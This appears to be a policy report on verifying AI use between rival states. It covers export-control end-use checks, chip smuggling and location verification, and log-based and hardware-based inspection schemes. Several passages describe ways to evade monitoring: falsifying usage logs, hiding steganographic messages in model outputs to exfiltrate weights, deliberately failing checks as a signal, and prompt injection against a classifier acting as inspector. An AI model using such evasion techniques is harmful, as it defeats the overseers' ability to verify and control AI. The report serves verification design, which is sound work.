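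After an unfavourable or unverified result, staff are supposed to add the company to an internal watch list, so that its future licence applications get extra scrutiny. An unfavourable result should also lead to a preliminary investigation. An unverified one can put the company on the public Unverified List. Exporters can then no longer ship some controlled goods to it under licence exceptions, and they need a signed statement from the company even for goods that require no licence. The Entity List is harsher, because exporters need a licence to ship to a listed company and usually can't get one.

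In October 2022 the Commerce Department set deadlines for cases in which a foreign government prevents a check. If the visit hasn't happened within 60 days of the request, the department starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, the company moves to the Entity List. A company can therefore lose its American suppliers because its government blocked the check, even if the company was willing to be inspected.

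### How many exports get a visit

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Its officers stationed abroad made about 88% of the visits. The bureau had 11 such officers in 2025, according to the text of a bill on congress.wiki, so each made an average of about 147 checks, or nearly three a week, often across several countries. The bureau grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that it had no long-term plan for how many people it needs.

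In the 2024 fiscal year, the US Commerce Department selected 174 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong, which received about 1.79 million exports that year. That is roughly one check per 10,000 exports, though the total includes many ordinary goods that nobody needs to follow.

The annual report doesn't give the number of failed checks, but the inspector general's audit gives results for 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, when Commerce was mainly looking for goods that other countries might pass on. Of the checks, 544 were favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

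The follow-up was poor. Only 8 of the 94 unverified checks led to a place on the Unverified List. In one case, a company didn't respond to the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody put its name forward. One company was added to the watch list 706 days after its case closed, and 15 were never added. The auditors looked for supporting evidence in the official files of 157 cases and found it missing in 111.

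### Weapons

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks American companies' foreign weapons sales before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. More than a third of the cases it closed in the 2024 fiscal year were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find continued problems*. The law firm's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements* put the share for 2025 at just under a third. These figures don't show how common violations are, because the department chooses cases that already look suspicious.

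The Defense Department's programme, Golden Sentry, covers weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. For the most sensitive items, such as shoulder-fired missiles, officials are supposed to check serial numbers regularly, which is difficult in a war. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that these checks were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion of such equipment sent to Ukraine. The delay didn't mean that anyone had stolen the weapons.

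An authorized recipient can also misuse an item. In 2018 Guatemalan officials drove jeeps donated by the Pentagon past the US embassy in an apparent act of intimidation, which a serial number check would not have detected. Congressional auditors later urged the Pentagon to find out whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance that recipients use equipment only for its intended purpose.

### Visits in China

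Under a 2004 understanding, American export-control officers who want to visit a Chinese factory must ask China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visit and sends an official along. The ministry also issues end-user statements for many licensed goods worth more than $50,000, so it vouches for the buyer and later controls the officers' access to it.

Before the 2022 deadlines, US officials complained that the ministry had prevented visits for about two years, a period that included the pandemic. On the day it announced the deadlines, Commerce put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List. The ministry then allowed visits, and by December Commerce had removed about 25 Chinese organisations from the list. Russia still didn't allow visits, and Commerce moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List. Russia had much less to lose, since the US had already cut off most of the trade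 in question.

Selected checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in fiscal year 2023, which began six days before the new policy. The end of China's pandemic restrictions probably also contributed to the increase.

The Commerce Department was responsible for some of the delay. Its Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined all 642 end-use checks selected for China and Hong Kong over five years. Commerce had left 99 of them open for months or years, and 23 of those had never taken place. Managers didn't know this until the auditors told them. The bureau agreed to improve its supervision but objected that these checks are only one part of its enforcement.

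### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers may have brought more than 450,000 of them into the country in 2024 and 2025. Each copy of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, a leading open model, would need 24 H100 chips. At that rate, the smuggled chips could run more than 18,000 copies. The true number of smuggled chips is unknown, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

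In the largest case so far, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security helped lead the investigation, but doesn't say whether an end-use check played a part.

US authorities have also hidden location trackers in chip shipments they thought likely to be diverted to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging stops being useful once someone unpacks the server. Finding a chip in China may not prove that it was diverted, because the US allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticises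 this policy for making enforcement harder. An investigator who finds an H200 in Shenzhen would have to trace its serial number to learn whether the sale was legal.

### Asking a chip where it is

A chip can also help show where it is. In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most about 100t kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem further away. A smuggler could still copy the secret code that identifies the chip and answer from a permitted location, so the code has to be hard to extract.

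CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* compares ways of verifying location and judges this method the most practical, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It recommends that an independent body run the servers and that a single organisation track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings and would mainly produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. The location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to distinguish between two warehouses in the same city. A chip without an internet connection can't respond, so an inspector would have to find out whether it had been smuggled or just switched off.

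Martin (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that Nvidia will require companies outside the US that specialise in renting out its chips to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors for US government audits, but Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start. It wouldn't cover a front company that buys servers under another description.

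A bill called the Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing.

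A House committee approved the chip security bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the last senator whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The chip security bill had not become law at that point.

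The committee's version gives Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. Commerce could choose pings, but periodic audits at the buyer's site would also qualify. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that audits must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the buyer can move the evidence first. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but this objection doesn't depend on it. The objection also applies to today's end-use checks, since Commerce normally tells the foreign government or the company that an officer is coming.

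### How nuclear inspectors do it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. It can do this partly because the material is measurable. A plant has to list what it holds, in what form and where, and inspectors compare the list with their own measurements. They then calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

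If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 35 kg and ends with 103 kg, then 2 kg is missing. Measurement errors could explain a small difference. The IAEA takes 8 kg as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, so it can judge which errors are large enough to matter.

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards agreements that give International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors a legal right to enter their declared sites. Many have also accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit other places, often with 24 hours' notice. But inspectors can't force their way in if a state refuses. North Korea expelled them in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty the following month. The five recognised nuclear powers don't have to open their arsenals to inspection.

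Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency compares what a state declares with what inspectors find and what other sources reveal, including news reports and scientific papers. She thinks independent researchers could soon build a similar public database about AI. She is less hopeful about inventories of the hardware in data centres, because no international body has the power to demand them.

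### A chip can be found, but a model can be copied

Inspectors can track an AI chip much as they track plutonium. The chip has a serial number and can only be in one place, so an inspector can visit to confirm that it is there. A model's weights are harder to track this way because they are a file, which can be copied and kept in many places at once.

| | Plutonium | AI chip | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
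| What an inspector can count | Its weight | Serial numbers | The copies its holder admits to having |
| Where it can be | One place | One place | Any number of places at once |
| What finding it there establishes | That nobody has removed it | That nobody has smuggled it | Almost nothing about other copies |
| How someone abroad can use it | Only after a shipment | Over the internet | Over the internet, or by downloading a copy |

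The nuclear calculation does not work for an AI model, because a laboratory can send a copy to an army and still have the copy it started the year with. The calculation would show nothing missing.

Checking what a product is used for is harder still, including for chips. Suppose an officer visits the imaging company in Kazakhstan, reads 64 serial numbers, watches the servers analyse some X-rays and gives a favourable rating. That evening the same servers could search drone video for military vehicles. Nuclear material can also be put to a different use, but turning reactor fuel into a bomb takes equipment and time, which gives inspectors a chance to notice. The imaging company would only need to load another model or send different pictures to the same one. It could go back to X-rays before the next visit and, with a few days' notice, delete the video.

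The person using the servers may not be in Kazakhstan. An army elsewhere could rent them remotely without any goods crossing a border. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access through the cloud a "path of least resistance" for organisations that can't buy restricted chips. The ownership checks in the American rule of November 2026 address only part of this problem. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* describes the growth of intangible exports as the biggest challenge for enforcement, because border inspectors have no physical goods to inspect.

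### What carries over

Some of the rules around these inspections would still be useful. Suppliers can make consent to inspection a condition of sale. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, forbids its members to supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear state unless the material is under safeguards. A developer that installs a closed model on a customer's premises could likewise insist on visits by an auditor, but downloading open weights involves no sale, so the developer can't impose the condition that way. A powerful customer can also refuse. Under the leaked terms of Project Nimbus, Amazon and Google promised Israel that they would not restrict its use of their services.

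The Unverified List lets Commerce penalize a company whose check it couldn't complete, without proving that the company misused the product. AWS does something similar when it suspends a customer who doesn't answer its questions about a suspected violation. A fixed deadline would make such penalties harder to evade. But the threat of a penalty works only if the customer still wants the product, as the different responses of China and Russia suggest, and if someone carries it out, which Commerce often failed to do.

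Penalties on sellers may be easier to enforce than penalties on distant users. In February 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, for supplying a company on the Entity List. Fines of that size give a seller good reason to check its customers. Similar fines on AI providers would have to come with the same minimum level of monitoring that a reporting duty needs.

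A small number of inspections is more likely to reach a smuggler's shipments if officials choose what to inspect by risk. If a smuggler sends 50 shipments and officials check one export in 10,000 at random, they have about a 0.5% chance of checking at least one of the 50. If officials can recognise the shipments as suspicious and check one suspicious export in 100, the chance rises to about 40%. With 174 checks a year, Commerce could check one in 100 of about 17,000 suspicious exports, but it would first have to identify those 17,000 among 1.79 million exports.

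Commerce's specialists have not searched past transactions systematically. The audit on Russia found that one specialist searched the previous 12 months, another went back up to five years, and none of them carried out a risk assessment. Outside auditors could make some of the post-sale visits if Commerce accredited them, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* discusses, but no accreditation scheme exists yet.

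An inspector of AI use could choose whom to visit in much the same way, starting with customers who hide their owners or whose activity doesn't fit their stated business. But the visit would have to be different, because looking at the imaging company's servers would not show what they had been used for. The inspector would have to ask for the usage log, which the company itself keeps.

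## Would a rival state trust a provider's records?

Suppose the United States and China agree not to use AI agents to break into each other's power grids. A month later, each government offers the other its largest providers' usage logs as proof that it has kept the promise. Neither side finds an attack on a power company in the 30 billion requests it receives. They learn very little from this, because a state that had broken the promise would offer logs that also showed no attacks.

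### How a log can mislead a rival

A state that wanted to cheat could leave some records out. If an attack used 30,000 of the 30 billion requests in a log, the log would still look complete without them. Even if a rival state could estimate the provider's total traffic to within 1%, 300 million requests could be missing without it noticing.

The state could instead alter the records, which would keep the total correct. It could replace each incriminating request with a harmless one of the same length, such as a homework question, or change the customer's name from a military unit to a university. A language model could write the 30,000 replacements.

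The provider's staff might also mislead an inspector because their government has ordered them to withhold certain accounts. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to help with intelligence work and to keep that work secret. American surveillance orders also often forbid companies to disclose the orders.

Even a complete and genuine log of a public chatbot's use might contain no evidence that an army is planning to attack a power grid, because the army would probably use its own copy of an open model or a classified system like Claude Gov instead.

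Harack and colleagues design their proposals on the assumption that a state will cheat whenever it can get away with it. They leave out agreements purely about intentions, because no evidence could show whether a state was keeping them. The promise about power grids has some of the same difficulty, because a power company searching its own control software for weaknesses may send much the same requests as an attacker.

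### Who can demand a log, and who can block it

The U.S. CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and remote computing services to disclose records in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the records are stored outside the United States. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gave US intelligence agencies a separate way to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, which McKinney celebrated in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (2026) for the digital rights group EFF. But a court approves the collection for a year at a time, and McDaniel explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) that companies must keep handing over material until the current approval runs out.

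Foreign governments don't get the same access in return. US law generally bars these companies from giving the content of messages directly to a foreign government. The US government can make exceptions by agreement, as it has with Britain and Australia. But under the legal text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site, the foreign government may not intentionally target Americans or anyone in the United States, or collect information for a third government. Britain therefore couldn't use its agreement to audit how Americans use AI or to collect data for China.

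The *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires organisations to cooperate when the police or security services need data for national security. It also forbids them to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body without the government's approval. A company that refuses the Chinese authorities risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan. One that discloses data abroad without approval risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and can lose its business licence. While the ban was still a draft, Borak's *China to punish data exports to overseas courts* described it as a defence against the reach of American law beyond the United States.

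The ban leaves room for a treaty, since Chinese authorities must handle foreign requests according to the treaties China has joined. The ban mentions only judicial and law enforcement bodies, so it is unclear how it would apply to an international inspectorate. But under an approval rule like this one, an American inspector would get logs only after the government under suspicion agreed to release them. The US government would probably also want to review American logs before China saw them.

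EU law matters if a provider keeps logs in the EU or serves Europeans. The GDPR restricts sending personal data abroad, and it generally doesn't recognise a foreign court's order unless an international agreement supports it. A provider that keeps a log in Frankfurt could therefore break European law by obeying an American order to produce it. American diplomats want such rules loosened. Heise's *US Government Intensifies Fight Against Data Sovereignty Initiatives* quotes a cable from US Secretary of State Marco Rubio that calls the GDPR's restrictions "unnecessarily burdensome".

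### What a sovereign cloud changes

Cloud companies respond to these worries with data residency, a promise to keep a customer's data in a particular country, and with "sovereign clouds", which may also have local staff or local owners. *Compelled Access Does Not Care Where Your Data Lives* (Bradshaw, 2026) distinguishes between where data is stored, who can read it and who can be ordered to produce it. Data residency only determines where data is stored. An American company that moves a log from Virginia to Paris still controls it, so an American court can still order the company to produce it.

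Encryption keys that only the customer holds give more protection, because the provider can hand over only an unreadable file. But a model normally needs readable text to answer a request, so unless special hardware prevents it, the provider could copy the request as it arrives.

Local ownership can change who has the power to compel disclosure. France's SecNumCloud certification limits foreign ownership for this reason. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels of sovereignty for sensitive government work. American companies can't meet the standards because of the CLOUD Act, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026). Anthony reported in *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (2026) that when analysts graded seven of the largest cloud companies on how much control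 they give customers, none had a solution to the CLOUD Act.

On 23 November Rubio told US diplomats to oppose such rules. The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026) lists the arguments he gave them, including that American companies can challenge orders in court while Chinese companies have no right of appeal. This difference matters more to a European customer who fears that someone will read its data than to a rival state that fears someone has edited a log. Chinese officials would also have noticed that Anthropic shut off two models in June after the US government put export controls on them. Foreign reaction to such controls was strong enough that Rubio circulated separate talking points about an American "kill switch", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*.

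Storing a French provider's log on a French-owned cloud would make it harder for the US government to obtain or tamper with the log. An inspector from a country that distrusts France would still have to ask whether the French government had done so.

### What the logs would give away

Honest states also have reasons to refuse to share records. A foreign intelligence service could use the private details in 30 billion requests for blackmail. The power companies' requests would be especially awkward to share, because to show that they were defensive, the United States would have to let China read a list of weaknesses in the American grid, some of them not yet repaired.

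A military's requests to an AI system could reveal where units are, what commanders are worried about and what they don't know. Metadata alone might show that a headquarters was working through the night before an operation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location or size of a country's computing capacity could reveal strategic information.

US law already treats some of this data as too sensitive to sell to China. A Justice Department rule restricts commercial access by six countries, including China and Russia, to Americans' sensitive data. It covers the precise locations of US military personnel, according to Baker McKenzie's *Spark for the US DOJ rule enforcement and/or new legislation*. A treaty that opened usage logs to Chinese inspectors would have to work around that rule or exempt the inspectors from it.

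Americans worry about allies too. US senator Ron Wyden's *Letter on Canadian spying bill C-22* asked for a review of whether a proposed Canadian law could force Apple or Google to help Canada spy on Americans. If a senator fears spying by Canada, the Senate is unlikely to welcome Chinese access to ChatGPT conversations.

### Who would inspect the records?

When two states make an arms control treaty, they nearly always inspect each other. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the other party 95% of the time and inspectors from an institution 4.9% of the time. In treaties with more members, the institutional share was 47.4%. The researchers see this as a strong precedent for an international inspectorate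 if many states join an AI treaty, but it is weaker than that because the share is still slightly below half. The analysis is also preliminary, since it came out of a two-day research event.

The best-known case of mutual inspection began under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This worked because missiles are large and have to leave the factory on a vehicle. American inspectors outside a Chinese data centre could not see the requests going in and out.

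Inspectors could learn more by visiting the provider, where they could watch staff copy a log and question the engineers who run the system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often make up for immature verification technology. But if the provider were Chinese, Washington would be most likely to believe American inspectors, whom China would have the most reason to suspect of spying.

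Governments find an international body's conclusions harder to dismiss as political. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the other party. But an international body would struggle to hire people who understand AI systems. International weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If the body employed Americans and Chinese, each government would also worry about what information the other's nationals took home. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists fear of Chinese espionage among the main obstacles to such an agency.

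A neutral country, such as Switzerland, could inspect the records, but both sides would have to trust it. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, each side chose two countries that had not fought in the war, and their inspectors watched ports for forbidden reinforcements. The American-led command complained that the Polish and Czechoslovak members were blocking inspections in the North, and in 1956 it stopped the inspections in the South. A neutral inspector of AI would also need engineers, protection against both sides' hackers, and a government able to withstand pressure from Washington and Beijing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that it is hard to find a third party everyone trusts, and suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

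### What states can find out by themselves

The Soviet Union long refused inspections on its territory, so the first nuclear arms agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and other intelligence, which each side used without the other's help. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses that forbade interfering with such methods and seven that forbade concealment, all in bilateral treaties.

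Satellites can find a large data centre and its power supply. Harack and colleagues think such methods reveal the broad outline of a state's investment in computing, but can't reliably show what the computers are doing. An intercepted message or an informant might reveal a particular operation. Baker and colleagues count intelligence as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. They caution that outsiders find intelligence hard to check, since a state that publishes its evidence may expose an informant.

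A state can also check its own providers' records for use by its rival. Anthropic detected the espionage group it linked to China without Beijing's help, because the group was using Claude. The US government would have much less reason to doubt Anthropic's logs than those of a Chinese company. But it would lose this source if Chinese hackers switched to Chinese models, and a treaty that drew attention to the source might encourage them to switch.

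*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have an international technical body collect declarations, monitoring data and inspection results and pass them all, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Each country would compare the material with its own intelligence and reach its own conclusion. They would not need an inspector whose verdict both accept, but each would receive information that the other was afraid to reveal.

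### Are the records worth having?

A rival state would have strong reasons not to rely on providers' logs. The state under suspicion controls them, and they may not include the most important operations. Checking them would also cause disputes, because a classifier would raise many false alarms, and some could lead one government to accuse the other of an attack that never happened.

Logs can be useful even to a rival state that doesn't trust them, because other evidence can contradict a false log. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. The agency's inspectors took samples that indicated it had done so more than once. The declaration was false, but it gave the inspectors a specific claim to test.

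| How the log is false | What might expose it | When that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removed the attack | The victim's network recorded malware contacting the provider at a known time | The attacker contacted the provider only from its own servers |
| Someone rewrote requests or renamed a customer | Payment records or interviews with staff contradict the log | Few people knew, or they lie well |
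| The state ordered the provider to hide accounts | An employee reveals the order | Employees fear prison |
| The army used its own machines | Captured equipment, an informant or an intercepted message | The operation was small and well hidden |

Suppose the United States initially thinks there is a 50% chance that China is cheating. If a cheat could always produce a clean log, seeing one wouldn't change that estimate. But suppose an outside check has a 30% chance of exposing a cheat and never accuses an honest state. If China passes one such check, the estimate falls to about 41%. If it passes six, the estimate falls to about 11%, provided the checks are independent. Independence would be hard to achieve, because the same security service might frighten the whistleblowers, coach the staff before interviews and edit the log.

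Providers' logs alone are nearly worthless between rivals. They are more useful for commercial services, where victims and foreign customers have their own evidence, than for military networks, where almost no outsiders do. Comparing a log with outside evidence tests the log only if the state handing it over has to commit to its version first. If China learns what an American power company's network recorded before it hands over its log, it can edit the log to match.

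## Can technical safeguards make usage records believable?

A state can commit to its version of a log without showing it to anyone. It computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of every record and gives its rival only the hashes. If the state later edits a record, the record no longer matches its hash. But a state could still hash a false log, so researchers have proposed hashing the traffic as it passes through the data centre's cables.

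*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the most detailed plans. Cankaya presents it as a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. Nobody has built the system yet.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose American inspectors are checking a Chinese data centre. An engineer at a Chinese power company asks a model there to find weaknesses in a substation's control software. A gateway decrypts the request and sends it to the servers through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The tap can't pick out the request because it receives a single stream of bytes that also contains other customers' requests, file transfers and maintenance traffic.

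The tap divides the stream into groups of packets, computes a hash of each group and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) adds protections for both sides. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the Chinese operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that the tap isn't leaking secrets. To protect the inspectors, the device overwrites packet details such as port numbers, which the operator could otherwise choose so as to smuggle out the results of undeclared work, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule.

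Each hash also has to cover enough text that inspectors can't work out the contents by hashing likely phrases and looking for matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could guess a meaningful passage of fewer than seven tokens within a month.

The model's answer passes out through the same tap. The operator keeps the full text of the traffic and writes a manifest, an index of which hashes belong to which request. A year of outgoing text from a data centre with 100,000 chips would fill at most about 1,260 petabytes. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Privacy would be a bigger obstacle than money, because many providers now delete ordinary business requests within 30 days, and customers could no longer choose zero data retention.

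Weeks later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator must produce the text behind them, and fails the check if any text is missing or doesn't match its hash. The text goes into a sealed facility inside the data centre. The facility holds at least three small groups of computers, including one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party. Each group rebuilds the request and answer from the packets, then reruns the request on the model that the operator declared.

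This step needs powerful chips, which neither government can fully trust. Cankaya's design therefore gives those chips the request but not the recorded answer, so a tampered chip can't pass the check by copying it. A much simpler computer then compares the chips' answer with the recorded one. If the answers differ, either the operator declared the wrong model or settings, or something malfunctioned. The facility releases a result to both governments only if all the groups agree.

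### Getting exactly the same answer twice

A chip rounds its results as it adds numbers, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps four digits gets 1,000 if it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, but it gets 1,001 if it adds the two small numbers first. Tiny differences like this can change a word in a model's answer even when the operator is honest.

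Inspectors could tolerate small mismatches, but the operator could use that tolerance to hide messages in the answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could hide about 0.1 bits. In a cluster of 200,000 fully occupied chips, that adds up to about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

Mismatches between repeated runs of a model are largely predictable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran models repeatedly on several types of Nvidia chip with standard software. The results were identical to the last bit as long as the type of chip, the software, the format of the weights, the division of work between chips and the number of requests processed together stayed the same. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step.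 Some routines for compressed models were exceptions because they add numbers in whatever order the processor's parts finish.

Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced, bit for bit, a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. So inspectors might not need the same chips as the operator. But he didn't try to make the program fast, and the largest open models have hundreds of times as many parameters.

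A customer who only wants to know whether a provider ran the right model can accept looser checks. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which customers repeat selected blocks of the provider's calculation inside secure hardware and accept a close match. The provider computes the scheme's hashes itself, which is less of a problem for a paying customer than for a rival government.

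### Judging the request without showing it

Repeating the work confirms that the declared model gave the recorded answer, but it doesn't show whether the rules allowed the request. To check that, the sealed facility would run the text through a classifier, or a language model acting as an inspector, and release only the verdict. Cankaya cites a design called Agentic Witnessing, in which a model reads private files and can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

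Nuclear arms control has a precedent for checking sensitive data without disclosing it. A system called CIVET analyses radiation measurements from a warhead and gives inspectors only a pass or fail result, because the measurements could reveal how the weapon works.

The two governments would have to agree on the classifier and check it for hidden instructions. If the operator keeps the text, they could recheck old records with better classifiers, so a cheat would have to disguise a request well enough to fool software that doesn't exist yet. But the text being inspected may itself contain instructions meant to mislead the model reading it, which is known as prompt injection. A failed check can also leak information, because a computer rigged to cheat could fail on purpose as a signal. Cankaya suggests an agreed limit on such failures, with an investigation if the number exceeds it.

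In the power company's case, the classifier still might not be able to determine whether the substation was in China or Ohio. The sealed facility protects the record from tampering, but it can't add missing information.

### How many requests must inspectors check?

Suppose a share f of the requests in a log is forbidden. A randomly chosen request is then permitted with probability 1 − f, and n of them in a row are all permitted with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that a sample of n requests contains at least one forbidden request is therefore

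1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Forbidden share | Requests checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | 95% |
| One in a million | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| One in a million | 1 million | 63% |
| One in a million | 3 million | 95% |

Inspectors can find common violations by checking a small random sample of requests, even in a huge data centre, because the sample size they need hardly depends on the size of the log. Sampling is much less useful for rare violations. An attack that used 30,000 of 30 billion requests would account for one request in a million, and inspectors would need to check about three million requests to have a 95% chance of finding part of it. If the only violation were one question about a pathogen, they would need to check 95% of the log for the same chance.

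Inspectors can combine samples collected over time. At 3,000 checks a day, they would make about 1.1 million in a year and have a 67% chance of catching a violation that made up one request in a million throughout the year. If the violation lasted only a week, the chance would be about 2%.

All these figures assume a complete log and a perfect classifier. Sampling cannot find a request that never passed through the tap. If an offender disguises forbidden requests so well that the classifier detects only one in ten, the chance of finding at least one with 3,000 samples falls from 95% to 26%.

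The classifier could also flag permitted requests by mistake, which could lead one government to accuse the other wrongly. If it flagged 0.1% of permitted requests and one request in a million were forbidden, a sample of a million requests would produce about 1,000 false alarms and contain, on average, one forbidden request.

Technical checks can give false alarms too. A hash might fail to match because someone cheated, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or because the software handled an unusual case badly. Cankaya worries that a cheater could blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and that inspectors would soon destroy the agreement if they treated every malfunction as cheating. He wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate, but doesn't specify a procedure.

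### Attestation by secure hardware

Some chips already have a secure mode that keeps the machine's owner from reading the data inside. These chips can also issue an attestation, a signed statement about which software is running. A provider could use attestations to prove that its servers run an agreed program that logs every request.

The secure mode slows chips only slightly when engineers set it up well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that throughput on Nvidia's B200 chips fell by about 1–3% with careful setup, compared with 30–40% under standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but they tested the secure and normal modes on the same physical machine, which makes the result more convincing.

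According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), customers using several of Nvidia's newer B300 chips together can't yet get an attestation for the software that manages the connections between them. This is a significant gap because the largest models run on many chips at once.

For rival states, the harder problem is trusting the chip. The attestation depends on a secret key inside the chip, and a government that owns the chip has the time and laboratories to try to extract it. China would also have to trust that an American company hadn't built in a way for the US government to eavesdrop. Neither side could settle this by inspecting the chip. Cankaya recounts that researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He relies on glass splitters partly because both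 sides can examine them under an ordinary microscope.

### Receipts from a sealed chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor that both sides can inspect. It would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and handle everything going in or out of the chip. It could then sign receipts for the chip's work, such as a statement that a certain model produced a certain answer, without revealing the text. If anyone tried to open the case, it would erase the signing key.

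The second processor could also enforce rules. For example, it could block a powerful model from running without agreed safeguards, or stop the chip if the owner skipped a required update.

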